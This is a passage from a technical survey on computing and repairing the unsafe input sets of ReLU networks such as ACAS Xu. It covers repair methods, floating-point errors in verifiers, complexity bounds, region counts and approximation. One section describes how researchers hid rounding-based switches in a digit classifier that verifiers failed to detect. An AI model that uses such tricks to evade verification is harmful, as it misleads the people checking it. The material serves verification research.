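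Outside the slices, the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations and broke none of 5,466 previously correct inputs. Ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning corrected 5,250 of the violations but broke 650 of the correct inputs. PRDNN's repair left 290 violations, so the network still violates property 8. The formal guarantee covers almost none of the input set because the ten planes have no volume in the five-dimensional input space.

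The guarantee, as Sotoudeh and Thakur describe it, also has a gap. Property 8 accepts either of two advisories, so its safe set isn't convex. At each corner, they required whichever of the two the original network ranked higher. If the corners of one region have different requirements, a third advisory can still win somewhere between them, much as in the earlier example with three scores. The argument is valid for regions whose corners all have the same requirement.

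For APRNN's local repair, Tao and colleagues selected boxes that contained violations of properties 1 to 4 or 8, and also required a single advisory throughout each box. The repair corrected all 169,625 known violations outside the boxes, but it made 0.60% of 283.8 million previously safe inputs unsafe, or about 1.7 million. If the two test sets were sampled equally densely, the repair created about ten times as many violations outside the boxes as it removed. PRDNN, given 1,368 points sampled from the same boxes, took 848 seconds. It corrected 92.58% of the violations outside the boxes and made 0.45% of the safe inputs unsafe, but left violations inside the boxes.

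The global repair avoids this problem by covering the complete input sets with 27,600 simplices, so every input to which the properties apply has a guarantee. Retraining with exact unsafe sets took about 36 times as long on this network, although on different hardware. Tao and colleagues do not report how often the globally repaired network agrees with the original, so we can't tell whether the faster repair preserves the original network's behaviour as well as retraining does.

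Majd and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to find two local groups of violations and corrected each by changing the output layer. No weight or bias had to change by more than 0.000098 for one group or 0.00114 for the other. These small changes show that the sampled points were easy to correct, but don't establish whether the surrounding regions became safe.

### Later methods and harder repair problems

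Later work has tried to avoid a separate patch for every region. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a property of high-dimensional inputs can involve very many activation patterns. Its tool, PatchPRO, also adds patch modules and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but it uses formal verification to repair the property directly rather than one pattern at a time.

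*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) addresses requirements, such as avoiding a collision, that can't be written as limits on the network's output. It repairs the controller using a second model that predicts the consequences of the controller's actions. For repairs at single points, the paper is too broad in describing earlier provable methods as limited to piecewise-linear networks, since Tao and colleagues also corrected networks with the smooth activation function GELU. But correcting 100 images this way lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 42 percentage points.

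Fixing the activation patterns in advance makes these linear programs tractable, but it can cause a method to miss repairs that exist. Tao and colleagues give an example in which three equally spaced inputs lie on a line within one linear region, and their outputs must be, in order, at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5. No affine map meets all three constraints, so PRDNN and REASSURE both fail. APRNN succeeds if the user chooses reference points that put a bend between the inputs.

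Finding the best repair without such restrictions is harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most $k$ parameters can make a network satisfy a property. If the new values come from a finite grid, this problem is in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works for every case?" Here, the choice is the new parameters and the cases are the inputs. If the new values can be any real numbers, the problem is in a similar class for real numbers. The paper conjectures that both versions are among the hardest problems in their classes.

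## Can the computed set be trusted?

An exact algorithm returns the complete unsafe input set only if the computer calculates with real numbers, the program has no bugs, and the network in use computes the same function as the network analyzed. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. Single precision keeps about 7 decimal digits and double precision about 16.

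Running the network on a reported unsafe input is enough to check it, but there is no such simple way to check that the list of unsafe pieces is complete or that no unsafe pieces exist.

### How a program can lose or invent unsafe inputs

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), the paper on the verifier ReluVal, gives an example of how rounding can hide unsafe outputs. A neuron's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and a program with a precision of seven decimal places rounds both bounds to zero. The next layer multiplies the output by 1,000, so the correct range is 0.00001 to 0.00002, but the program still computes zero. If an unsafe output depends on this neuron, the program misses that output.

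Solver tolerances can cause a verifier to report a violation that doesn't exist or miss one that does. A linear-programming solver accepts a point that breaks an inequality by less than a small tolerance, often about $10^{-6}$. In the two-neuron example, the output is $2x_1$ near the right-hand edge of the square, and its maximum is 2. If outputs of 2.000001 or more are unsafe, the network satisfies the property, but the solver could accept $x_1 = 1.0000005$, which lies just outside the square, and report a violation.

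A program can avoid such false pieces by discarding every polytope thinner than the tolerance, but it then also discards real pieces that are just as thin. For example, if outputs of 1.999999 or more are unsafe, the unsafe set is a strip $5 \times 10^{-7}$ wide, and the program would discard it.

Methods that store vertices have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues decide whether to cut a polytope by checking whether the neuron's sum $g$ is positive, negative or zero at each vertex. Rounding makes zero hard to recognize. In double precision, for example, $0.1 + 0.2 - 0.3$ gives about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$. A program that treats this result as positive may cut off a sliver that doesn't exist, but one that treats all tiny numbers as zero may miss a real cut.

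When a cut crosses the edge between a positive vertex $v_+$ and a negative vertex $v_-$, the new vertex is

$$v = \frac{g(v_+)\,v_- - g(v_-)\,v_+}{g(v_+) - g(v_-)}.$$

If both values of $g$ are close to zero, rounding errors make up a large part of them, and the new vertex can land far from its correct place on the edge. Later cuts then start from this misplaced vertex.

Misjudging the sign of a neuron's sum near zero usually does little harm, because ReLU is continuous. If the sum is within $\delta$ of zero, the neuron's output is wrong by at most $\delta$. If the later layers magnify this error by a factor of at most $K$, the network's output is wrong by at most $K\delta$. An input whose output lies deeper than $K\delta$ inside the unsafe set therefore stays unsafe despite the error. An engineer can compare the worst violation in each piece with $K\delta$ to see which pieces could be artefacts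 of such errors.

A shallow piece can still be large. If the output is constant over a region and lies exactly on the threshold, even a tiny error can change whether the whole region is classified as unsafe. Replacing a strict inequality with one that allows equality can have the same effect. In the six-neuron example, that replacement could make a quarter of the square count as unsafe.

### Disagreements about ACAS Xu

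In the 2020 comparison by Yang and colleagues, Reluplex reported that 40 networks violate property 2, while ReluVal and the face-lattice method reported 39. The extra one was network 1,7, for which Reluplex returned an input that gave the scores −0.00, 0.30, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. This input does not violate property 2, which forbids the first score, "clear of conflict", from being the highest, because here that score is the lowest. The other five tools found that the network satisfies the property.

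The first score would have to rise by 0.30 to violate the property, so this was not a borderline case. Rounding in a single run of the network is very unlikely to cause an error that large, so the fault probably arose during the solver's search. The ReluVal paper had already attributed some of Reluplex's false counterexamples to rounding. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) also reports false counterexamples to property 2 on two safe networks and attributes them to a rounding bug.

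In a separate disagreement, the 2022 repair paper by Yang and colleagues reports 35 unsafe networks, while earlier papers report 36. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding and don't name the extra network, but their 2020 results narrow it down. Property 2 originally applied to 36 networks, and only 3,3 and 4,2 satisfy it. The other 34, together with network 1,9, which violates a different property, make 35. A false violation on either 3,3 or 4,2 would raise the count to 36. Network 1,7 can't be the explanation, because property 2 did not originally apply to it.

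Some discrepancies in published results are unrelated to arithmetic. The detailed table in the 2020 paper lists network 1,5 as safe for property 2 under ReluVal, but the summary counts it as unsafe. The running time in that row, 387.48 seconds, is the same as the time for network 1,8, so the cause is probably a copying error.

### Checking a finished set

To confirm an unsafe piece, an engineer can run the network on a point well inside it. The corners are a poor choice because many lie on the border between safe and unsafe inputs. In the two-neuron example, the output at the corner $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is exactly the threshold, 1, so even a tiny rounding error could make the corner look safe. The engineer should also check that the test point lies inside the property's input set.

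*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* tightened its check for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The organizers now require the input to meet its constraints exactly, and they run the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't count against a tool that proved the property. According to the report, the verdict on a borderline input may still depend on the software that runs the network.

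Random sampling can reveal missing pieces. If they cover a share $p$ of the input set, $n$ uniform samples all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Yang and colleagues ran network 4,7 on 2,000 random inputs, and every output lay in the computed reachable set. If 2,000 samples reveal no missing inputs, the missing share is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but a smaller piece could easily go unnoticed.

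The test should compare inputs as well as outputs. Deleting duplicate polytopes in the two-neuron example left the reachable set correct but lost unsafe inputs covering 12.5% of the square. Comparing only outputs would never detect this loss, but checking whether each unsafe sample lies in one of the computed pieces would probably detect it within a few dozen samples.

Another check is that the volumes of the linear regions must add up to the volume of the input set, as the areas of the four triangles do in the example. A shortfall larger than the rounding error in the volumes means that a region is missing. This check requires keeping the safe regions, or at least their volumes.

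Another check is to compare the face-lattice method with NNV, which finds cuts in a different way. Their region counts agree in 103 of the 104 ACAS Xu results for properties 1, 3 and 4 that both completed. The exception is network 4,9 on property 4, where the table gives 2,566 regions for NNV and 1,591 for the face lattice. The 1,591 also appears in the row above, which again suggests a copying error. The matching counts are good evidence that neither program loses many regions, although they don't prove that the regions have the same shapes.

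Programs can also fail because of ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) presents test problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. These problems revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. VNN-COMP 2026 included a version of this test and a separate set of 100 problems whose answers the designers knew in advance. Small networks whose unsafe sets one can work out by hand would serve the same purpose for a program that computes complete sets.

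### Exact arithmetic and checkable proofs

Rational arithmetic removes rounding from the analysis. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so the network's stored weights are exact fractions. If the property's limits are fractions too, so are the coordinates of every polytope's corners. But these fractions need more digits as the computation proceeds. An ACAS Xu network multiplies seven weight matrices, and a product of seven single-precision numbers can need 168 binary digits, compared with 53 in double precision, before the sums and cuts add more.

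Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an exact solver does not guarantee a correct result if the program prepares the solver's input with rounded arithmetic. A less demanding option is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the correct value always lies between them. ReluVal does this. The tool in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* does too, but only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed. An exact algorithm could use such bounds to label doubtful inputs as undecided instead of classifying them as safe or unsafe.

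A program can also supply a proof with its result, so that a much simpler program can check it. The proofs use the Farkas lemma, which states that the inequalities $Cx \le d$ have no solution exactly when there are multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

$$\lambda^{\mathsf T} C = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda^{\mathsf T} d < 0.$$

In the earlier backward search, for instance, one candidate piece required $x_1 - x_2 \ge 3$ inside the square. Rewriting this as $-x_1 + x_2 \le -3$ and adding the limits $x_1 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$ gives $0 \le -1$, which is impossible, so the piece is empty. The checker only needs the three multipliers, all equal to 1, and does not have to solve a linear program.

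The same idea could certify that a computed unsafe set is complete. The proof would record every cut and both of its sides, and give multipliers for every branch that the algorithm discarded as safe. The checker could then confirm that the remaining pieces include every unsafe input.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) tested such proofs for ordinary verification by adding them to Marabou. The checker accepted the whole proof for 97 of 113 ACAS Xu queries. Across the other 16, 77 branches failed the check, probably because of numerical errors. A failed check leaves the verdict unproved but doesn't show that it is wrong.

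The checker must also be correct. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a system for both programming the checker and proving it correct.

### When the deployed network is a different function

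Exact arithmetic and proofs establish facts about the network as a function of real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so it computes a slightly different function. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines the newest standard format for properties, lets users specify that a question is about real numbers, because many solvers handle only such questions.

Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's proof wrong. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on networks that classify images. For each of 64 images, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the classification. They then took the changed image closest to misclassification and added tiny random changes, so that rounding errors might alter the classification. Across five ways of computing the same network, they found a misclassified image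 in 82 of 320 cases.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploit the order of addition. In single precision, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again because the format can't store the next whole number. Take the sum

$$\underbrace{1 + \dots + 1}_{512} + 2^{24} - 2^{24}.$$

Adding the terms from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with $2^{24}$, each 1 it adds is lost to rounding, and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues built neurons of this kind into a digit-recognition network, where they act as hidden switches that change its answers. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one altered network classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

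In tests of eight verifiers in ten configurations, all of them missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the altered networks. Analysing the network in full precision would help only if the deployed network also runs in full precision.

These networks are deliberate attacks with enormous weights, so they don't show that an ordinary controller changes its behaviour this much. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error in adding $n$ numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, in any order, to

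$$\frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i|,$$

where $u = 2^{-24}$ in single precision. For the sum above, the limit is about 1,026, which covers both 0 and 512 and so would expose the danger. For 50 numbers between −1 and 1, it is less than 0.00015. One would still have to carry these errors through all the layers and know the precision and method of calculation, and the resulting bound may be very loose.

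The task is easier if the hardware always performs the same operations in the same order, because the analysis can then follow that order and the hardware's rounding rules. *TorchLean* (2026) supports this kind of reasoning in the proof assistant Lean, with separate definitions for real-number and 32-bit calculations.

Jia and Rinard suggest another solution, which is to restrict the network's values to a grid. If all weights are multiples of $s_1$ and all the values they multiply are multiples of $s_0$, every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the error in a computed sum is always less than half of $s_0 s_1$, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple removes the error. But the restricted network is a different network, so it needs its own analysis.

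### An empty set after repair

Yang and colleagues stop retraining the network as soon as the computed unsafe set is empty, and they place the training targets just outside the unsafe region, so some outputs of the repaired network may be barely safe.

The two-neuron network shows how rounding can make the computed set wrong for the deployed network. Its repaired output is $y = w(h_1 + h_2)$, and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. Suppose training stops at $w = 0.49999999$. The largest output in real arithmetic is 0.99999998, so the unsafe set is empty. But the nearest single-precision number to this weight is 0.5. If the engineer analyses the network in double precision and deploys it in single precision, the output at $(1, 0)$ is exactly 1, which is unsafe.

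An engineer can guard against this by repeating the last analysis with a larger unsafe set, such as all outputs of 0.99 or more. If no input produces an output in this larger set, the network satisfies the original property on any hardware whose outputs differ from the real-number outputs by less than 0.01. The repair with $w = 0.49$ passes this test because its largest output is 0.98. For ACAS Xu property 2, the engineer would require some other score to exceed the score for "clear of conflict" by a fixed amount.

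Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the error in both the verifier and the deployed network. In their experiments, random changes overcame a margin as large as 0.00032. If a manufacturer moves the controller to a different processor or software library, the margin in the real-number analysis stays the same, but someone has to prove the error limit again.

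## How many pieces can the set have, and where does exact computation stop?

Even without rounding errors, an exact analysis may take too long to finish. Deciding whether any unsafe input exists can be hard, the list of unsafe pieces can be too long to write down, and the volume of the set can be hard to compute. A network can have one of these problems without the others.

Suppose that each of $d$ inputs runs from 0 to 1, and that a network with two hidden neurons per input computes

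$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl[\max(0, x_i) - \max(0, 2x_i - 1)\bigr].$$

Each bracket is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. If outputs of $\tfrac14$ or less are unsafe, an input is unsafe exactly when it is close enough to a corner of the input cube. With two inputs, the unsafe set is four small triangles, one in each corner of a square. With 50 inputs, the network has only 100 hidden neurons, but the unsafe set has $2^{50}$ pieces, or about $10^{15}$.

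For this network, it is easy to decide whether the set is empty, because every corner of the cube gives an unsafe output. The volume is also easy to find, because all the pieces have the same shape and together fill $(\tfrac12)^d/d!$ of the cube. But no computer could list the pieces for 50 inputs. Merging them would not help, because any convex set containing two of them would also contain safe inputs.

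### Deciding whether the set is empty

The standard proof that this decision is NP-complete turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has at most three parts, as in "A or B or not C". No known algorithm solves all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

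We can build the network by adapting a construction from Stargalla and colleagues. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs $\max(0, 1 - s)$, where $s$ is the sum of $x_i$ for each unnegated variable in the clause and $1 - x_i$ for each negated one. At a corner of the cube, this neuron outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.

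The clause neurons are not enough on their own, because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. For example, no choice of values satisfies all four of the clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". But at the input $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, every $s$ equals 1 and all four neurons output 0. (Stargalla and colleagues make this point with only three of the four clauses, which do have a solution.) The function $g$ solves the problem by penalizing inputs that are far from a corner. The complete network computes

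$$f(x) = \tfrac14 - g(x) - \sum_j \max(0, 1 - s_j(x)),$$

and outputs of $\tfrac18$ or more are unsafe. If a corner satisfies every clause, the output there is $\tfrac14$, which is unsafe. Suppose instead that no corner does. Where $g(x) \ge \tfrac14$, the output is at most zero. Where $g(x) < \tfrac14$, the nearest corner makes some clause false, so that clause's $s_j$ is at most $g(x)$ and its neuron outputs at least $1 - g(x)$. The output is then at most $-\tfrac34$. The network therefore has an unsafe input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and it needs only one hidden layer.

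Unless every 3-SAT problem can be solved quickly, this result also rules out an algorithm that always runs quickly when the unsafe set has few pieces. A safe network's unsafe set has no pieces, so such an algorithm would have to prove quickly that any safe network is safe. Pruning can therefore save a lot of work on many networks, but not on all.

The puzzle network needs one input for every variable, but a controller may have only five inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The algorithm visits every linear region and solves a linear program there for each output constraint. The time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

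In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than visiting every region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a fixed number of layers, the running time must grow roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power proportional to $d$. The proof relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The paper also proves that if the number of layers can grow, the decision is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

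### The largest possible number of regions

If the unsafe outputs form a convex set, each linear region contains at most one unsafe piece, so the number of regions limits the number of pieces. We can compute this limit exactly for a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. Each neuron switches on or off across a hyperplane in the input space, which is a line if there are two inputs. Let $r(N, d)$ be the largest number of regions that $N$ hyperplanes can create in $d$ dimensions.

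When we add the last hyperplane, the other $N - 1$ cut it into at most $r(N-1, d-1)$ parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so

$$r(N, d) = r(N-1, d) + r(N-1, d-1).$$

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and in zero dimensions there is only one point, so $r(0, d) = r(N, 0) = 1$. The rule is the same as the one for Pascal's triangle, and it gives

$$r(N, d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i}.$$

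For a fixed number of inputs $d$ and a large number of neurons $N$, this sum is roughly $N^d/d!$. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^N$, so every activation pattern can occur.

In a deeper network, the second layer's neurons divide each region of the first layer with hyperplanes whose positions differ from region to region. Each layer can therefore multiply the number of regions by up to $r(n, d)$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. For an ACAS Xu network, $r(50, 5) = 2{,}369{,}936$, and six layers give a bound of about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ regions. This is far below the $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) conceivable activation patterns, but still too many to list. The actual number can be tiny in comparison. Tran and colleagues found 421 output sets for network 2,8 on the inputs of property 3.

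Some deep networks do have exponentially many regions, even with one input. On inputs from 0 to 1, the two-neuron layer

$$t(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$$

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Chaining $L$ copies produces a zigzag with $2^L$ straight sections. If outputs of $\tfrac34$ or more are unsafe, the unsafe set consists of $2^{L-1}$ separate intervals, one around each peak. Fifty layers of two neurons would produce more than 500 trillion of them.

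### The numbers that researchers have measured

In a 2020 paper, Yang and colleagues computed exact reachable sets for seven test networks with two or three inputs. Each output set corresponds to one linear region or part of one.

| Inputs | Layers | Neurons | Output sets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 16,760 | 25 s |
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 4,339 | 8 s |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 192,709 | 13 min |
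| 3 | 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 7 min |
| 3 | 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 14 min |
| 3 | 19 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 5.6 h |
| 3 | 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 3.9 h |

For two inputs and one layer, the formula gives a maximum of 125,251 regions with 500 neurons and 500,501 with 1,000. The measured numbers are lower partly because a neuron's line can miss the input range and two lines can cross outside it.

The true numbers of regions are lower still. Yang and colleagues divided the input range of the two-input networks into 1,024 equal parts to process them in parallel, so a region that extends over several parts is counted once in each. If the parts form a 32-by-32 grid, each neuron's line can cross each of the grid's 62 dividing lines once. The network with 1,000 neurons would then have between about 130,000 and 192,000 regions, or 26% to 38% of the maximum. For the two networks with 500 neurons, the grid could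 account for most of the output sets.

In the deeper networks, the number of regions does not reliably grow with the number of neurons. The largest network has about half as many output sets as the next largest, and the networks with 1,427 and 2,292 neurons have the same number. All four networks come from chaining a controller with a model of the system it controls.

Typical networks have far fewer regions than the layer-by-layer bound allows. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that before training, when the weights are random, the average number of activation patterns is at most the total number of neurons raised to the power $d$, regardless of the number of layers. In the paper's experiments, the limit also described networks well during training.

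More recent counts support this result. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained networks to sort points into three groups and then listed every linear region in the whole input space. The table shows the average results for networks with five inputs and 16 neurons per layer. The third column is $r(N, 5)$, the maximum number of regions if all $N$ neurons were in one layer.

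| Hidden layers | Regions found | Maximum with all neurons in one layer | Layer-by-layer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 47 million |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 330 billion |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Arranging the neurons in several layers made little difference to the number of regions. (The average in the first row was actually 6,884.87. Almost every one-layer network of this size has exactly 6,885 regions, so some of the searches probably missed one because of rounding.)

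We can use this pattern to estimate the number of regions in an ACAS Xu network. A single layer of 300 neurons with five inputs has at most about 20 billion regions. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range, and property 1 about one part in 5,000. If all regions had the same volume, property 3 would contain about 500 regions and property 1 about 4 million. The actual numbers were between 88 and 70,631 for property 3, and at most 1.3 million for property 1. Because regions vary greatly in size, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for a single network. Even so, it suggests that the numbers for ACAS Xu are small because of both the typical behaviour of trained networks and the narrow input ranges of the properties.

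The enumerations of Gaines and Bi also show where exact computation currently stops. Their algorithm solves one linear program per neuron in every region, or about 320 million programs for a four-layer network with 5 million regions. For two networks with 128 neurons each, one with eight inputs and the other with ten, they found complete enumeration intractable and stopped after 8 million regions. By the same one-layer estimate, these networks could have about 1.5 trillion and 250 trillion regions respectively, which would be hard to list even on a computer thousands of times faster.

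### Counting and measuring

Counting the unsafe inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. Marzari and colleagues prove that it is #P-complete if each input variable can take only finitely many values. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT instance. The unsafe set of the network $f$ above has one separate region for each solution, so an algorithm that could count the regions would also count the solutions.

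The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. It did not finish within 24 hours on networks of the same width and depth with five or ten inputs, or on the ACAS Xu networks. Boetius and colleagues later computed exact unsafe shares for three ACAS Xu networks, so a time-out does not always rule out an exact result later.

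Predicting how many regions an exact analysis must process is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's linear regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even roughly approximating the number is NP-hard under four of their six definitions of a region. These four definitions depend only on the function the network computes, so the approximation result does not cover the activation regions that exact algorithms usually list.

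Counting activation regions requires little memory, however. A program can try all $2^N$ patterns one at a time, use linear programs to check whether each one occurs, and store only the running total. This search would still take far too long for a network with hundreds of neurons.

The volume of a single unsafe piece can be hard to compute too. Suppose the piece is the part of the unit cube where $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d \le b$, with every $a_i$ positive. Its volume is

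$$\frac{1}{d!\,a_1 \cdots a_d} \sum_{K \subseteq \{1, \dots, d\}} (-1)^{|K|} \max\Bigl(0,\; b - \sum_{i \in K} a_i\Bigr)^{d}.$$

The sum has one term for each corner of the cube, and computing this volume exactly is #P-hard in general. With five inputs there are only 32 terms, so the difficulty for a controller like ACAS Xu is the number of pieces. With hundreds of inputs, the volume of even one piece can be too hard to compute exactly, although randomized algorithms can approximate it efficiently.

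### Why images are harder than controllers

The number of inputs affects the size of each polytope as well as the number of polytopes. A box with $d$ inputs has $2d$ sides but $2^d$ corners. The box for ACAS Xu has 10 sides and 32 corners. The box for a 784-pixel image has 1,568 sides and $2^{784}$ corners, which is far too many to store.

Star sets avoid this problem because they store inequalities. Most of these inequalities are redundant. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all choices of weights, a network's linear regions have at most $2d$ sides on average, however many neurons the network has. An ACAS Xu region therefore needs about ten inequalities on average, plus any that come from the property. The number of regions, rather than the complexity of each one, makes the complete list too long.

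Tran and colleagues tested star sets on five networks that recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They started with an image of the digit 1, allowed every pixel to change by up to $\delta$, and searched for the largest $\delta$ at which the network was certain to give the same answer. On the smallest network, with 140 neurons in five layers, the exact method succeeded up to $\delta = 0.0058$ and then ran out of memory. On the other four, with between 250 and 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour time limit. An over-approximate version finished on all five, but on the smallest network it could prove safety only up to 0.0048.

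The formula for one layer helps explain these failures. Suppose 40 neurons in the first layer are undecided, meaning their sums take both signs within the input range. They can create at most 821 regions with two inputs, but up to $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, with 784 inputs, because every on/off combination is then possible. A small $\delta$ helps because it leaves fewer neurons undecided.

Wide input ranges cause the same difficulty when there are few inputs, as with NNV's time-outs on ACAS Xu property 1.

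### What a better algorithm could change

Some of these failures are due to the software rather than the problem. NNV did not finish the two-input network with 1,000 neurons in ten hours, while the face-lattice method took 13 minutes. Depth-first search and pruning can also save memory and time.

A better algorithm could also produce a shorter list by merging neighbouring pieces whose union is convex. But any list, however it is computed, needs at least one polytope for each separate failure region, and more if a region is not convex. A hybrid zonotope avoids this limit because it represents the set without listing the pieces.

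An engineer can shorten the list by analyzing a smaller range of inputs. If regions are spread fairly evenly, halving the range of each of five inputs reduces the number of regions by a factor of up to 32. Analyzing all 32 parts of the original range would not reduce the total, since regions that cross a boundary between parts would be counted more than once. But many computers could share the work, and each part that finishes gives a complete answer for its own inputs.

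## When is an approximation of the set enough?

If the complete list of unsafe pieces would take too long to compute, an engineer can use a simpler set that is close to it. An over-approximation contains every unsafe input but also some safe ones. An under-approximation contains only unsafe inputs but misses some of them. The right choice depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Approximation of the unsafe set | Effect of the error |
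|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup controller wherever the network might fail | over | needless switching |
| Show that at most a given share of inputs is unsafe | over | the limit is too high |
| Show that at least a given share is unsafe | under | the limit is too low |
| Collect unsafe inputs for retraining | under | some failures stay out of the training data |

An over-approximation of the unsafe set is a poor source of training examples because some of the examples would already be safe. ART's loss has a similar problem because it can penalize outputs that the network never produces.

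Most published experiments approximate the inputs that lead to a desired output. Everything outside an under-approximation of the safe inputs is an over-approximation of the unsafe ones, though possibly a very loose one. In ACAS Xu network 4,9, for example, 0.15% of the inputs violate property 2. An under-approximation that covers 90% of the safe inputs leaves out about 10.1% of the input range, which is almost 70 times the size of the unsafe set. A direct over-approximation of the unsafe set that is 10% too large would cover only 0.165% of the range.

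### Linear bounds, polytopes and splits

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, introduced a method that the extended paper *PREMAP* develops for both kinds of approximation. It starts by replacing each undecided neuron with two straight lines. If the neuron's sum $z$ runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

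Substituting these lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the network's output. Each bound becomes a linear inequality on the inputs, and these inequalities, together with the limits of the input set, define a polytope.

In the two-neuron example, the output is $y = h_1 + h_2$ and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. Both sums run from $-2$ to $2$, so

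$$\alpha_1(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha_2(x_1 - x_2) \;\le\; y \;\le\; x_1 + 2.$$

Every input where the lower function is at least 1 is unsafe. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these inputs form a triangle of area 0.5. With both set to 1, they form the rectangle $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$, which has area 1 and covers 80% of the unsafe set. The upper function is at least 1 on the whole square, so the over-approximation does not rule out any inputs yet.

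*PREMAP* chooses the values of $\alpha$ that make an under-approximation as large as possible, or an over-approximation as small as possible. It estimates the volume from $N$ random inputs $x_j$. Simply counting the inputs inside the polytope would give no gradient to follow, so the method uses a smooth substitute,

$$\frac{\text{volume of the input set}}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma\Bigl(\min_i g_i(x_j)\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

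where the polytope consists of the inputs with every $g_i(x) \ge 0$. (The program also smooths the minimum.) An input just outside the polytope counts for almost a half, so the optimizer can tell when the polytope is moving in the right direction, even if it is still empty.

The algorithm then picks the part of the input set with the largest estimated gap between the polytope and the true preimage, and splits it. It can halve the range of one input or cut where a neuron's sum changes sign. After a neuron cut, the neuron's output is exactly $z$ on one side and zero on the other, so its two lines are no longer needed. In the example, cutting on the first neuron and then the second gives these areas:

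| Neurons split | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 |
| first | 1.125 | 2.67 |
| both | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The user can stop at any point and still have a valid approximation. Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting never shrinks an under-approximation, apart from the effects of randomness in the optimization.

### When the procedure becomes complete

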